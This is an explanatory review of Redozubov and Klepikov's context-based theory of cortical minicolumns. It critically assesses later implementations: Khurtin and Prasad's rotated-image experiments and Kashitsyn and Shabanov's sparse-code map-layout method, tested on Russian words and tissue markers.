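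Redozubov and Klepikov don't answer this objection. They write that experiments have repeatedly shown minicolumns to be the main functional element of the cortex, and they cite Keiji Tanaka's work on the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Tanaka described columns of cells that respond most strongly to similar but slightly different features of objects. His work is evidence of an orderly arrangement, but it doesn't show that each column transforms information in its own way and checks the result against a complete memory.

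Tanaka's columns may even count against the model. If a minicolumn represents a viewing angle, it should respond to any familiar object at that angle, whether a face or a cup. A column that prefers one kind of shape looks more like the feature detector Redozubov and Klepikov want to replace. Redozubov could reply that contexts form around concepts too, so a column that prefers a shape represents that shape's context. But then almost any pattern of responses would fit the theory, and Tanaka's columns would no longer support it over its rivals.

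Redozubov and Klepikov also say modelling can show that each minicolumn is an independent computer. They cite the programs page of Redozubov's *Logic of Thinking* website. Neither of his two programs from 2014, the trap calculator and the wave simulator, models a minicolumn.

Direct observation would be difficult because, according to the paper, most of a neuron's computing happens in receptor responses of about one millivolt, which current instruments can't record across the whole cortex, and the spikes researchers do record are only the end result. That may be right, but it leaves the central claim untested for now. A computer model of even a few hundred context processors, learning their own rules from examples, would at least have shown that the scheme can work.

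### The case for copying the brain

Redozubov and Klepikov conclude that it would be strange to build artificial intelligence without trying to copy what millions of years of evolution produced. The human brain is the best tool anyone knows for handling varied information and inventing new things. They also argue that people learn from few examples, whereas training a brain the way artificial neural networks are trained would take longer than a lifetime.

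Developments since 2020 count against the first argument. Large language models are artificial neural networks, the kind of system Redozubov and Klepikov expected to run into the combinatorial explosion. Yet these models have become capable at a wide range of tasks, including conversation, programming and mathematics, without copying the cortex.

Nobody has put comparable money or computing power into context processors, so comparing them with neural networks is not a fair test. The networks' success also doesn't settle how the brain works. They might work in ways unrelated to the cortex, or they might have learned something like contexts in their weights. The paper notes that its model resembles Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, which keep track of what an object is separately from how it is positioned, and which learn by adjusting weights in the ordinary way. If ordinary training can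 produce that separation, engineers can get the benefit of contexts without copying a minicolumn.

The argument that people learn from few examples has held up better. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that amount. This gap is a reason to study how brains learn. It would support Redozubov's account in particular only if a program based on contexts learned from similarly little data, and he and Klepikov reported no such program in 2020.

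## What the team and its ideas became after 2021

Redozubov's last known publication with a firm date is the third part of «Формализация смысла», on how contexts form, which appeared in late 2021. The latest trace of him is in *Validation of Contextual Model Principles through Rotated Images Interpretation* (2026), where Khurtin and Prasad thank him for guidance and for discussing how to interpret their results. Some of that help may date from 2025, since their code was online by May 2025. It is unclear what Klepikov has done since 2020, or whether TrueBrainComputing still exists.

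Others have meanwhile turned parts of the theory into working programs. Illia Khurtin and Mukesh Prasad, at the University of Technology Sydney, tested the idea of contexts. Dmitriy Kashitsyn and Dmitriy Shabanov, who both say they did early experiments in Redozubov's team, worked on how to encode information before any context is applied to it, and neither pair cites the other.

### Contexts tested on rotated images

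Redozubov and Klepikov had no program to show in 2020. Khurtin and Prasad introduced the theory to computer scientists in *A Contextual Model for Visual Information Processing* (2024) and built a small program two years later. Its context module transforms a picture in several ways, and an ordinary convolutional network determines which version it recognises best.

The network learned only upright handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. It recognised 98.87% of 10,000 new upright digits, but only 19.84% when the digits lay on their side, where guessing would give about 10%.

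The context module learned from a different set of 180 icons, expanded to 81,000 by shifting and rotating them. For each context, it received images before and after a known transformation. At first, the rule for a pixel allowed every lit pixel in the transformed image as a possible destination. Further examples eliminated the destinations that stayed dark, until few remained besides the correct one.

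With eight contexts, one for each angle from 0 to 157.5 degrees in steps of 22.5, accuracy never fell below 95.34%. A second version combined each rotation with 225 possible shifts, for a total of 1,800 contexts. None of the test digits had been shifted, so the extra contexts could only add wrong answers, and accuracy at the worst angles dropped to 81.95%. This suggests the theory may have trouble with the million contexts it needs.

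The results for Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, were more mixed. The network alone recognised 85.28% of upright images and 10.53% of those turned by 90 degrees. The context module greatly improved recognition of rotated images but reduced accuracy on upright ones to 76.24%.

Khurtin and Prasad write that the model generalised to unseen rotations, but only the pictures were new to the context module. The test angles were the same eight it had learned. The task was also easier than if each image had been turned at random, because every image in a test set had the same rotation and the program carries the winning context over to the next image until another does better. They don't compare the model with the obvious alternative, a program that uses ordinary graphics software to turn each picture back by each of eight fixed angles and keeps the network's most confident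 answer. They also don't run the rival methods they discuss, such as capsule networks. They accept that their model can't yet compete with fully developed ones.

Even so, the module learned rotation from icons and applied it to digits and clothes without retraining. Redozubov and Klepikov wanted this separation of things from transformations, and it works at least when someone labels every transformation during training. The experiment leaves out the idea that each context has its own copy of memory. A single conventional network does all the recognising and learns by adjusting weights.

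### Codes that preserve similarity

Kashitsyn and Shabanov set out what they call a discrete approach to machine learning in a long 2025 paper. Shabanov is presumably the Dmitry Shabanov whom Redozubov thanked in 2014. Kashitsyn led the research, and the two men paid for it themselves. They say the approach is based mainly on Redozubov's work, and that many of his concepts were never properly formalised in scientific articles. They cite all three of his Habr series alongside his papers.

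They represent a concept by a sparse bit vector, a string of zeros and ones in which only a few are ones. If a vector has 128 bits and 12 of them are ones, the number of possible codes is:

$$\binom{128}{12}\approx 2.37\times10^{16}$$

Two such codes chosen at random share about one bit on average. The chance that they share six or more is roughly one in 8,000, so a large overlap is unlikely to be an accident. To encode "red apple", a program can switch on the bits for both "red" and "apple" in one code. A search of the memory for "red" will then find "red apple".

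Combined codes fill up with ones, as the mixtures of signals did in the 2014 model. Kashitsyn and Shabanov deal with this by giving every bit a priority, which they call its colour, and discarding some bits when the total exceeds a limit. Depending on the task, they can keep the bits that distinguish close neighbours or those that make distant concepts comparable.

Their biggest change from the 2014 model, which used random codes, is that similar things must have similar codes. To encode a temperature, a program would cover the scale with overlapping ranges and assign each range a random bit. Temperatures of 20 and 21 degrees fall within many of the same ranges and so share many bits, while 20 and 90 degrees share only the bits of the widest ranges.

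### Arranging codes on a map

The next stage, the code space layout, arranges the codes on a flat grid so that similar ones are close together. Each cell of the grid represents a cortical minicolumn and holds at most one code, far less than the full copy of memory that a minicolumn had to store in the 2020 model.

The program starts from a random arrangement, picks two codes, A and B, and calculates whether swapping them would help. It compares two sums over all the other codes on the map:

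$$E_{\text{stay}}=\sum (s_A d_1+s_B d_2),\qquad E_{\text{swap}}=\sum (s_B d_1+s_A d_2)$$

For each of those other codes, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are its similarities to A and B, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its distances from the cells A and B now occupy. The program swaps A and B if the second sum is lower.

Suppose a third code, C, has a similarity of 0.9 to B and 0.1 to A, but is nine cells from B and one cell from A. C adds 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 to the first sum and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 to the second, which supports swapping A and B. Weak similarities count for little or nothing, and the threshold for counting them rises as the map takes shape. Once the broad arrangement is stable, a faster version, limited to the area around each pair, refines the details.

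The basic method compares each pair of codes with the whole map. Giving all n codes a chance to move takes about n/2 pairs, and therefore about n²/2 comparisons, or more than four trillion for Kashitsyn and Shabanov's largest map of about three million codes. The faster version avoids much of this work. They say that the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the map, which is true of a single step with a fixed number of pairs. They also say they were aiming for simplicity rather than speed.

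In one trial they encoded 10,000 combinations of an angle and a strength. The best coding they describe in detail produced 5,622 different codes, and the layout formed a pinwheel, with the angles arranged around a centre like the hues on a colour wheel. In the visual cortex of cats and other mammals, cells that respond to lines at different angles also form pinwheels. Kashitsyn and Shabanov cautiously suggest that the cortex may organise itself in a similar way. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because the codes were designed to preserve the circularity of angles, so many methods that put similar codes side by side would tend to produce a wheel. Codes with too little overlap gave broken maps, and getting a good map took some adjustment by hand.

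Detectors then turn the map into new codes. Each detector is roughly a circle around a cluster and has its own random output bit. When a new input arrives, the codes that resemble it become active. Each detector with enough activity inside its circle switches on, and the bits of the active detectors form the output. Large detectors respond to whole regions and small ones to part of a cluster. The output can serve as the input to another map, so the process can continue in layers.

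### What remains of Redozubov's theory

Kashitsyn and Shabanov keep Redozubov's preference for discrete signals and his use of the cortex as a guide. They also store memories as separate items, which avoids the overwriting he objected to in artificial neural networks. Even so, the same word can get a different output code when the map changes and the program rebuilds its detectors. Kashitsyn and Shabanov expect the old and new codes to remain similar enough to use together, but they don't measure how similar they are.

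The algorithm doesn't use waves, synaptic traps or receptor clusters. Kashitsyn and Shabanov leave contexts, the centre of Redozubov's later theory, for future papers. They stress that their present codes are structural rather than semantic. The code for a word represents the parts it is made of, not its meaning, so their results can't show whether Redozubov's account of meaning works.

### Tests on words and tissue

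Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They usually divide a word in only one way, often without regard to its root and ending. Kashitsyn and Shabanov think this wastes information and blame it for errors such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Their program splits each word in several ways, so "definition" becomes both "definit·ion" and "de·fin·it·ion". It encodes each reasonable split twice, using more bits for the beginning of the word in one code and more for the end in the other.

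For Russian, they took 565,668 sentences of up to five words from Tatoeba, a public collection of example sentences, and obtained 505,193 different fragments. Their first map had 419,566 codes but represented many roots poorly, so they added more codes. A programming error then made all the new codes look alike, and these gathered in a cluster a third the size of the map.

After they corrected this, one short ending still formed no cluster, although 8,772 codes contained it. They blamed part of the problem on codes with too many ones. The early codes could have 40 ones in 128 bits, enough for two random codes to share 12 or 13 of them. They changed how they assigned bits to letters, then changed it again for one-letter endings. The final map had 3,037,878 codes and still contained incomplete clusters and areas of what they call "rubbish".

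The map reflects word structure, since words with a common root or ending activated some of the same areas. The word «красивая» ("beautiful") switched on 80 detectors, 30 of which contributed to its 256-bit code. The English map also formed clusters, though Kashitsyn and Shabanov describe it only briefly.

They give no accuracy score for either language. They judged the Russian map by trying test words, changed the encoding when the results disappointed them, and tried again. There was no separate set of words to check the finished system on, so nobody can tell how often it gets a word's structure right. They also appeal to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. Yet their final encoding depends on a hand-written table that sets how many bits each word fragment receives, which is close to what Sutton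 warned against.

The other main test used immunohistochemical markers, antibodies that make particular proteins visible in a slice of tissue. Kashitsyn and Shabanov chose an area from public images of colorectal cancer that contained a tertiary lymphoid structure, a cluster of immune cells that resembles a lymph node and forms near inflammation. They averaged each of 13 markers over small patches, so each point on the map was a list of 13 ordinary numbers. The test therefore covers the layout method but not the sparse bit vectors.

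Ki67 and PCNA, which both mark dividing cells, fell in the same cluster, and FOXP3, a marker of regulatory T cells, formed its own pinwheel. CD4 and CD8a overlapped on the map, although they normally mark different types of T cell. Kashitsyn and Shabanov traced this overlap to the images, where the two proteins occupy the same places and so fall into the same patches. They think the patches were probably too large, and they report some false positives. They claim no scientific significance for the results, but the test is a reasonable check on the program because they chose a tissue for which they already knew roughly what a good map would look like. They don't compare their map with one made by an established tool such as UMAP.

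### Claims still to be tested

The paper does not compare its approach with neural networks. Kashitsyn and Shabanov say that the two are too different to compare easily, but they describe a possible first step. A researcher could feed the detectors' activity into a small language model of the GPT-2 type, in place of its usual input, and see whether the model learns better. They object that this would test only the encoding and not their future work on meaning. That is true, but the encoding is what they have built so far, and this experiment would be the most useful test of it.

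Without such a test, there is little reason to accept their larger claims. They expect their models to cost less to train, to keep learning without forgetting, and to distinguish fact from fiction. They call their chapter on applications "highly hypothetical in nature". One of those applications is strong AI, which they hope to reach through a memory that can accumulate experience without limit. In 2025 they were working on image classification and had built parts, but not all, of a discrete transformer, a version of the design behind today's language models.
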